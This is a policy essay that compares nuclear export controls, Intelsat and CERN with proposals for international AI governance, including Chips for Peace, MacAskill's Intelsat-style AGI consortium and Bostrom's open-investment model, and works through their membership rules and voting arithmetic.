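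At first these conditions covered only the exported goods. A buyer could admit inspectors to its imported reactor while engineers who had trained there worked at an uninspected plant elsewhere. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its own nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same requirement in 1992. After that, a state that wanted to keep even one plant closed to inspectors had to give up nearly all legal nuclear trade.

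The group could demand this because buyers had few alternatives. Most power reactors are light-water reactors. Miller counts twelve countries that made fuel rods for them in 2017, compared with 31 that had operating nuclear energy programmes. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the group, as did all five main countries that built reactors for others.

### India, North Korea and Iran

The 1992 rule should have made India choose between nuclear trade and its weapons, which it tested again in 1998. But in July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that the United States would sell India nuclear fuel and reactor parts, although American law barred this trade with states that did not allow safeguards on all their facilities. Carnegie Endowment (2005) reported that Bush had promised to seek changes to the law and to the suppliers' guidelines, and warned that the deal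 could do far-reaching damage to American non-proliferation goals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver in 2008. In return, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards but kept the others and its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

The waiver has a reasonable defence, since inspectors gained access to reactors they could not visit before. But the main motive was strategic. Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains the deal as an American attempt to counter China's growing power in Asia. States that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access could see that India had kept its weapons and obtained access anyway. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, wanted similar terms but did not get them.

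Fuhrmann's statistics suggest that India's case fit a broader pattern. Between 1950 and 2000, suppliers were more likely to sign nuclear cooperation agreements with military allies and with states that shared an enemy with them. States pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. As with the clubs that Davis studied, governments cared more about alignment than about entry conditions.

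North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. American intelligence had spotted one of them under construction in 1982 and realised two years later that its large size made it well suited to producing plutonium. Satellite images later showed that the reactors were not connected to power lines. By 1992, IAEA analysts thought North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

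In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and a consortium led by the United States was to build it light-water reactors. Construction began in 2002 and stopped the next year, when North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Soviet Union had given it nuclear assistance for peaceful purposes, and the treaty's withdrawal clause did not require it to return what it had received or stop using what it had learned. An AI consortium could avoid part of this problem by completing its inspections of a new member before supplying it with anything.

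Iran is still a member of the treaty. In the 1960s the United States supplied it with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it. Iran later built plants to enrich uranium, which the treaty does not forbid. Power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited Iran to 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade.

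Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since the first attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month, for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first attacks, as Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports.

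Iran refuses access to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its conditions have been met. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Whether or not he was right, an inspection report on a country's nuclear sites would be useful to anyone planning to bomb them. A register of a state's computing centres could similarly help someone hack or bomb them, so an AI consortium would have to protect its inspectors' findings even from its own members.

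In September Iranian legislators submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider withdrawal. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, summarised the opposing case made by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat. He calls the treaty's double standards serious and long-standing, but thinks Iran should stay because leaving to build a weapon could expose it to more attacks before it had a credible deterrent.

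The treaty does not guarantee that a member in good standing will be safe from attack. Israel never joined it, and the United States belongs as a nuclear-weapon state, so Iran's two opponents are exempt from the inspections they want Iran to accept. A government deciding whether to give up a military use of AI may look at Iran and ask for a security guarantee as well as technology.

### Does civilian aid lead to weapons programmes?

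If peaceful nuclear aid helps states build bombs, offering it as a reward undermines the bargain's purpose. Political scientists have tested this mostly by comparing states that received aid with states that did not.

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, which allow one country to send another nuclear technology, materials or know-how. It found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

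In his thesis, which contains an early version of the study, Fuhrmann followed each country year by year until it began a weapons programme, controlling for factors such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. One additional agreement raised the chance of starting a programme in a given year by 11%, or by 12% with a different set of dates for the weapons programmes. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its programme began, and Fuhrmann put its risk 88% higher by the second date. He added up eight increases of 11%, but the increases compound in this kind of model, so the risk more than doubles. Other factors mattered far more. Having a military rival raised the yearly chance by 868%, and having an industrial base raised it by 325%.

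Counting agreements is a crude way to measure aid, because an agreement to train a few physicists counts as much as one to supply a reactor. Japan received 122 agreements and Belgium 93, and neither sought a bomb. A government considering weapons also has a reason to collect civilian agreements before its programme officially begins, in which case the aid is partly a result of its interest in weapons.

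In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower group of transfers, "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building weapons, supplies of large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own models, it did not reliably predict which states would start a weapons programme. The two results are compatible, since sensitive assistance may speed up a project without being the reason a government began it.

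*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the IAEA's technical aid. According to Miller, it found that states receiving aid related to the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is the most awkward finding for the bargain, because the agency that provided the aid also carries out the inspections.

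Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements. From 1954 to 2000, countries without an operating power reactor began weapons programmes in 0.25% of years, and countries with one did so in 0.17%. The comparison reverses if countries still building a reactor are counted as having an energy programme. The rate is then 0.20% for countries without an energy programme and 0.51% for those with one. These percentages rest on very few cases. The 0.51%, for example, represents four weapons programmes in 780 yearly observations. Miller then ran nine regressions with different measures and controls and found no statistically significant link in any of them. In seven, energy programmes were associated with a slightly lower chance of seeking weapons. Among states that had already begun a weapons programme, four of the nine with an energy programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight without one.

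Miller agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects work against this. An energy programme attracts the attention of inspectors and spies, and it makes a country depend on foreign fuel and parts that sanctions could cut off. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of a developing country's weapons capacity.

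Miller's results don't refute Fuhrmann's, because Miller wasn't testing whether nuclear supply in general leads to weapons. Many countries in Fuhrmann's data signed power-related agreements but never started building a power reactor. Know-how may well be riskier than a working reactor, since a government can keep using what its scientists have learned without new deliveries or inspections. But because there are so few weapons programmes to study, I would put more weight on the mechanisms than on the percentages.

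### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a similar bargain for AI. His scheme relies on computer chips because a few allied countries dominate their production. He estimated that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips. These countries could therefore do with chips what the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with reactors and fuel.

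Each member would promise to regulate frontier AI within its borders by common safety standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks. It would monitor the largest providers of computing power to find out who was training frontier models. Members that gained the most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. The options include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving states to help design the benefit-sharing from the beginning, because some of them think the IAEA's programmes fell short and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

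Members would also work together to stop outsiders from developing, buying or stealing high-risk models. They would protect model weights against theft and coordinate export controls on chips, and might extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. One precedent is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

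An international body would negotiate the standards, and each state would apply them through its own laws. The body's experts could inspect member states, and members could review one another, as governments do in the Financial Action Task Force. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe would admit most states willing to accept the package, but he leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. He writes that if China built its own chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China were admitted, so Chips for Peace depends on a supply monopoly that China is trying to end.

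One part of the proposal is fairer than the NPT. All members, including the United States, would regulate their frontier developers, whereas the NPT exempts five states from its main ban. But O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient towards their own leading companies, and would find it even harder to regulate models they develop themselves for national security. The countries that make the chips would also decide in practice who could be cut off.

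Governments have not adopted the scheme. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an agency. The United States for a time sorted all countries into three groups for chip exports, but the Trump administration moved to replace that rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some later proposals still exchange chips for safeguards, but these safeguards protect the supplier's position, whereas O'Keefe's were meant to bind the supplier too. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power.

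*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists historical precedents for each article of its draft treaty. It cautions that a precedent shows that governments can put a measure into practice, but not that the measure will be effective.

### Counting uranium and copying models

Nuclear safeguards work because uranium can only be in one place. If someone takes 10 kg from a plant, the plant has 10 kg less, and the bookkeeping can reveal the loss as "material unaccounted for". Copying model weights creates no such discrepancy, because the original stays where it was, and inspectors could visit the computing centre the next day and find every file in place. The weights of a large model fit on a few portable drives, and a thief can also send them over a network.

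*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of nuclear verification. It focuses on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because compliance with those rules looks relatively feasible to check. Inspectors could count the chips, record where they went and visit the largest sites, but they would still miss a copied model.

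Inspectors can also infer less about a state's intentions from counting its chips than from measuring its uranium. Enrichment to 60% is far beyond what a power station needs, so Iran's stockpile was alarming in itself. The same AI chips can train a medical model or one that designs weapons, and O'Keefe calls the wider range of harmless uses the most glaring flaw in his analogy. Quantity can still be a clue. In 1998 Iraq bought several machines for breaking up kidney stones and ordered 120 spare electronic switches, which can also detonate nuclear weapons. The size of the order aroused suspicion, and the spares never arrived. An unexplained order for 100,000 AI chips would deserve similar attention, but a commercial data centre can be a plausible reason to buy that many.

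Unlike an AI model, a light-water reactor needs new fuel regularly, so its supplier keeps some influence for as long as it runs. A government that has copied a model's weights can go on using them after it leaves a consortium, though it would miss later versions. O'Keefe wants benefits that are useful to members but leave a defector with nothing dangerous, and he thinks this may be crucial to the whole plan. Access to models that stay on the consortium's own computers fits that description best, because the other members could end it on the day a state gave notice. But a state relying on this access would lose much of its privacy, since whoever runs the model could see what its ministries and companies ask. Before joining, it would also have to trust the consortium not to cut it off over an unrelated dispute.

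## Intelsat, and the proposal to copy it for advanced AI

The nuclear exporters mostly dealt with buyers one at a time and attached conditions to each sale. The United States and its allies instead tried joint ownership for communications satellites. In 1964 they founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), whose members owned the satellites together, paid to use them and voted according to their shares. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes building advanced AI in much the same way. It keeps the small group of founders, the weighted votes and the invitation to latecomers, but adds penalties for countries that reject its limits on AI training.

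### Few founders, then an open door

The United States had the technology to build the satellite system alone. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the decision to share the system to the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. If the government had left the field to AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, the result would probably have been a network for the rich countries, where most of the telephone traffic was.

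Although the system was meant for the whole world, the United States kept the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the UN. It also wanted votes weighted in its own favour, whereas developing countries were likely to ask for one vote per state. The European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. American negotiators brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law that created COMSAT. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the world.

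Latecomers could join Intelsat easily. The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Applicants had to accept a share of the costs and, after the first six months, meet whatever financial conditions the governing committee set. The treaty had no values test and did not require a promise of peaceful use. Nineteen governments were on the founding list, and 45 had signed by February 1965, including India, Indonesia, Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

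The only political condition for joining was membership of the Union, which was almost universal. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal, records that every UN member except four new states belonged to the Union, as did seven states outside the UN. The seven included West Germany but not East Germany. Governments that did not recognise each other could still take part in Intelsat. Israel signed the treaty, and so did Syria and Iraq. When Algeria accepted the later, permanent agreement in 1972, it declared that applying the agreement did not mean recognising Israel, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

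Intelsat could be this open partly because members gained little they could use as a weapon. They received satellite service, a return on their capital and free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts. The contract rules excluded anything to do with launchers, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. Because the founders kept the most dangerous knowledge from every member, they did not have to decide which governments to trust with it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to let members use a model without giving them its weights.

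### Control through votes

Each member had a quota, a percentage that fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. The treaty's annex gives the United States 61.0%, against 8.4% for the United Kingdom, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2.0% for Japan. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the nineteen quotas in the annex add up to 100% only if it is 61.0%.

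As new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but latecomers could never hold more than 17% between them. The lowest possible American share was therefore

61.0% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

Forethought proposes almost the same floor, 50.5%. The United States would keep its majority however many states joined, so admitting them would reduce its control very little.

A simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could pass them alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. At the founding this meant 73.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches,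 so Europe could delay the project but not stop it. In practice the committee reached most of its decisions unanimously.

The treaty counted new members' quotas and the financial conditions for joining as important decisions, and the 60-day shortcut did not apply to them. At first, therefore, an applicant needed terms that both the United States and part of Europe would accept. The expulsion rules were also commercial. A member three months late with a payment lost its rights, and after three more months the committee could treat it as having left.

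### Renegotiation and the Soviet rival

The European governments accepted American control because it was temporary. The interim treaty required a conference on permanent arrangements, and those arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give every party a chance to influence general policy. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, strengthening Europe's position. The United States was willing to accept less influence later in exchange for more at the start because the most important choice, the type of satellite, came first. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the Earth and can serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations.

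At the conference that opened in 1969, Kuwait's delegates objected that if shares were based on use, fewer than ten countries would hold more than two-thirds of them and govern the organisation (Intelsat, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Under the 1964 quotas, the United States and the United Kingdom alone had held more than two-thirds, with 69.4% between them.

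The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the board and spread the excess equally among the other board members. A substantive decision needed either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, whatever their votes. With 40%, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but a nearly united board could now overrule it. The agreements also created an assembly that gave each state one vote and dealt mainly with general policy. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

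Intelsat's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971) made membership even easier by allowing any state in the Union to accede once it, or a telecommunications body that it chose, had signed an operating agreement. The article on accession did not require existing members to vote on applicants. The assembly could vote by a two-thirds majority to expel a state that broke its obligations. Intelsat was not allowed to provide specialised services such as navigation for military purposes, but members could run their own satellites for national security, so they did not have to give up military use of the technology.

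The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. On paper it treated small states better, because each member had one vote on its board. Under its founding agreement, as amended in 1996, any government can join by declaring that it shares the organisation's goals and principles and accepts its obligations. In the early years members could use channels on Soviet satellites for free. Yet Intersputnik remained tiny, because equal votes did not make up for a weaker service. Intelsat had achieved global coverage two years before Intersputnik was founded, and a telephone network is worth more to each user as more countries join it.

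The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat as an owner during this period, but it became a customer and sent observers to meetings. According to *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat*, the Soviets showed interest in membership in 1985. They could buy the service without joining because Intelsat charged everyone the same rates for the same type of use. The American government had no comparable way to sell a rival the benefits of a dangerous technology.

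Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for more than a decade. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's main reason for supporting a service that kept prices low in poor countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### MacAskill's nine founders

MacAskill set out his plan in a note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, with a draft treaty attached. He defines AGI more strictly than many do, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The consortium would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

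MacAskill's proposed AI consortium would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill wants a group of democracies to agree on a common position before approaching Washington, much as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks. He acknowledges that his list is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States would not accept a more representative one.

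MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips, to improve the chances that China will take part. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. A footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the note, suggests that Taiwan might receive cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories. Taiwan would have reason to find this insulting, and it has considerable power to hold out for better terms because the founders would need its factories from the start.

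China would also be invited to join later. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse. Any other country, or the European Union, could buy shares if it agreed to the rules. Very large companies could invest too, but only countries would have votes.

MacAskill prefers democratic founders partly because he expects them to reflect more on moral questions and to be more willing to compromise and trade. He also argues that a coalition is safer than a single democracy, because each member would fear being disempowered by the others and would demand checks. He also reasons that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

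To illustrate the last argument, suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting dictatorial power. The chance that at least five of them do is less than one in a thousand. But this protection depends on the nine having equal votes, and in MacAskill's plan the United States alone has a majority, so the argument applies only to decisions that require more than a simple majority. Leaders' ambitions may not be independent either, since the prospect of controlling AGI could tempt several at once.

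### The training limit and good standing

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the consortium's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Reaching the limit would take about four months of uninterrupted work on 100,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second. The consortium could change the limit, and would probably have to lower it as training became more efficient, because otherwise governments could train equally capable models below it without approval.

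The note is inconsistent about how strict this rule would be. Its summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, while the draft treaty allows such training with permission and oversight. The treaty version leaves more room for private companies and national projects, and is less strict than MAGIC's ban on advanced work outside one laboratory.

A country that does not join can still be in "good standing" if it meets two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would receive:

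- part of the project's profits
- paid access to models that the consortium had chosen to make available, and the right to trade in new products that AI had developed
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a promise of a fair share of resources that AI had made newly valuable

Ten per cent of the shares would be reserved for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive about 0.03% of all shares from the equal half. A country with a sixth of their combined population would receive another 0.8%.

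Countries not in good standing would lose all of these benefits and be cut out of "any AI-related trade". If AGI can do essentially every economic task, most goods and services will eventually involve it, so a ban on AI-related trade will come close to a general embargo. The ban would also hurt the members that imposed it, especially if the target were China.

Good standing lets the consortium limit dangerous training without giving every state a say in its decisions. It also leaves states little choice about accepting the limit, because the same one applies to members and non-members. Joining adds a vote, profits in proportion to investment, and the right to buy frontier chips. The draft defines these as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, or anything better. A country that kept all the rules but stayed out would therefore depend on the consortium's models and have little chance of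 building up its own computing power.

The founders would decide who had lost good standing, and the draft provides no appeal. Intelsat's 1971 agreement, by contrast, sent legal disputes to a tribunal of three arbitrators. An appeal matters because governments often deny responsibility for cyberattacks, and the evidence may come from a member's own intelligence service. The conduct rule is also lopsided, because a non-member that hacks a member loses its benefits but the draft specifies no penalty for a member that hacks a non-member.

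### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. The American majority would decide ordinary matters. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of the work, describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

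Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company, choosing the AI's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights. They also include deciding whether a non-member is in good standing and refusing an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules. The draft therefore appears to admit such applicants by default, whereas an applicant to the UN must win a vote to get in.

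The founders together have 52 + 15 = 67% of the shares, a third of a percentage point more than they need to refuse an applicant. If all shares count towards the total, they can do this without other members' votes, but only if they all agree. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 1.9% and one of them supports the applicant, the remaining founders have about 65% and need support from outside the group. The United States can block a refusal, because everyone else together has only 48%, but it cannot impose one alone.

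The result changes if some shares do not vote. Companies would not have votes, and the draft does not say whether unsold shares or the shares reserved for countries in good standing would count. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the reserved shares would not vote. The possibilities are:

| Shares that count towards the total | Total | United States | All founders | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
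|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, voted or not | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Founders' shares and the 23 points for sale, all bought by states | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| Founders' and reserved shares | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

If the reserved shares do not vote, the United States can make every major decision alone until other states have bought at least 11 of the 23 points on sale. Selling those points to companies instead would preserve American control. So the rule meant to restrain the United States would be weakest at the beginning, when the consortium would choose its developer and might be judging its first applicants.

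In the proposal's summary, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), another safeguard that the draft treaty leaves out. Under this rule, the United States could never carry a major decision alone, however few shares voted, and any four founders could block one. This rule matters more than the exact percentages, and a real treaty would need to include it.

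MacAskill also suggests physical limits on American power. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the consortium would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six founders had to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse the shared switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those.

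### Whether China would buy a minority share

China could at most buy the 23% on sale, competing for it with every other country and some of the world's largest companies. Even if it bought all of it, it could not stop the founders from making a major decision. In the first row of the table, China's 23% and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing come to 33%, just short of the third that a veto requires. In the second row, China would have 25.6% of the votes and would need the support of several founders to block a decision.

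Membership could also be very expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. If he is right and members pay in proportion to their shares, China would pay $230 billion for its 23%, and the eight smaller founders would together pay $150 billion. In return, China would get profits, chips and some influence, but it would have to put its own frontier training under the supervision of a body its main rival controlled.

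Intelsat's history gives some support to the idea that China might accept rules it had not written. The People's Republic joined the Washington-based organisation in 1977, four years after its permanent agreements took effect. But by then the United States had at most 40% of the votes, and China did not have to give up a satellite programme to join. Taiwan's government had originally signed the treaty in China's name. When the People's Republic joined, it declared those signatures illegal and void and insisted on being the only China. It is therefore doubtful that leaving Taiwan off the founders' list, while letting it buy shares, would be enough to bring China into an AI consortium.

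The Soviet Union is the closer comparison because, like China today, it had the technology to run its own system. It stayed out, founded a rival and bought the American-led service when that was useful. China might similarly prefer to remain outside and trade for access. Under MacAskill's plan, however, even a customer in good standing must stop unauthorised training above the limit, the condition China would most dislike. If China refused, the trade ban would give it another reason to race. MacAskill lists as a disadvantage that his plan is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

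China's answer could change if its leaders believed that AGI was close and that they were losing the race, or that nobody could build it safely at speed. The plan's offer of some of the profits and a promise to respect China's sovereignty would then be better than nothing. But the founders would be asking China to trust that promise just as they gained the power to break it. Equal status from the start would be more reassuring, though MacAskill has ruled it out because he does not expect Washington to agree.

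The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than it was in 1964. MacAskill's treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could expect fairer terms because the American lead was shrinking. A country that controls AGI may instead extend its lead, and Forethought acknowledges in its earlier history that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. Before the project builds AGI, a government considering membership would be wise to demand permanent rules for the period afterwards.

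### MacAskill's later doubts

MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished research that he does not expect to continue, and he thinks many of the details are wrong. From the start, he worried that such a project might be badly run, fall behind competitors because of bureaucracy, or concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the note, for two reasons. He now thinks it more likely that a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI without needing more chips, will be fairly muted. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

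Both changes weaken the argument for a monopoly, whose main benefit was to give the leading project time to slow down at a dangerous moment. They have less effect on his other argument, that no single country should control superintelligence. That argument would support shared oversight of the leading developers even if states never pooled their AI development, and it would not require cutting off countries that declined to join.

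### Buying shares instead of joining

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. This would need no new treaty at the start. The government of the country where a company was based, most likely the United States, would regulate it and could stop it from releasing an unsafe product. A government that wanted a say could buy shares without needing a group of founding members to admit it.

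Bostrom would encourage rival states to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A governance precondition could apply to voting rights instead of ownership. His example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company might reserve the 1,000-vote shares for key parties.

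The effect on control can be large. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with ten votes each and 10 with 1,000 votes each, for a total of 900 + 900 + 10,000 = 11,800 votes. A state that owned 200 of the ordinary shares would receive 20% of the profits but cast only 1.7% of the votes. The founders and their government would remain in charge, while the outside state would have a financial stake in the project's success.

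Investment also carries less risk of proliferation than some forms of joint development, because shareholders receive money and votes and do not need to see the model weights. The same is largely true of ordinary members in MacAskill's plan, but the founders would hold pieces of the encrypted weights and have data centres on their territory. Bostrom likewise suggests spreading data centres across countries, mainly to make it harder for the American government to seize the company.

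The main practical advantage of Bostrom's model is speed. Several large AI developers already have outside investors, so governments could move towards the model without first agreeing on a constitution. Private money would cover much of the cost, and existing company law would protect investors. Bostrom also hopes that powerful people in many countries would defend a company in which they owned shares. However, governments have seized private property before, and the temptation to do so would be much greater if a company controlled AGI.

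Bostrom argues that open investment would be more inclusive than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality where 1 means that one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had none, the figure would be about 0.96. By this measure, open investment would still be very unequal, but less so than the national project. People without savings could benefit through taxes or through funds that bought shares for them, but they would have little direct influence.

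Bostrom acknowledges that other governments may consider an Intelsat-style body more legitimate than an American company, and may prefer that profits not go through the American tax system. China might also be more willing to shut down its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one. In Bostrom's model, rivals could invest and keep racing, and he does not expect shares alone to make them abandon their projects. At best, investment might make them race a little less urgently.

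Open investment would not end the screening of states either. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, can block a stake or restrict an investor's votes and access to information. Bostrom says investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with Washington, might need special waivers. Without them, the American government would decide which rivals could buy shares. An excluded state would have even less say in that decision than an applicant to MacAskill's consortium, where the other founders at least have votes.

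## CERN, and Europe's plans for a joint AI laboratory

Intelsat's founders kept rocket technology from the other members, so they never had to judge which governments to trust with it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, avoided the same judgement by publishing its findings. Politicians who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a large public laboratory that several states pay for. They talk less about publication, although it allowed CERN to admit such different countries.

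### How CERN chooses its members

Eleven West European states and communist Yugoslavia founded CERN. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars CERN from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Every member has to accept an amendment in writing before it takes effect, so a single government could stop the others from dropping either rule.

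CERN's rule against military work doesn't apply to its members' own programs. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when it signed the Convention, and France tested one in 1960. Anyone may use CERN's published results, even for military purposes. This has caused little trouble because research on high-energy particles, unlike a reactor or an enrichment plant, is of little help to a weapons designer. Members also kept their own secrets, since the Convention doesn't require a state to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

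States that helped prepare for CERN's creation had a right to join. Any other applicant needs the unanimous approval of the member states, so a single one of the current 25 can block it. Each member has one vote regardless of its contribution, which depends mainly on national income. Existing members have a financial reason to admit new ones, because newcomers pay towards equipment bought before they joined, which lowers everyone else's bills.

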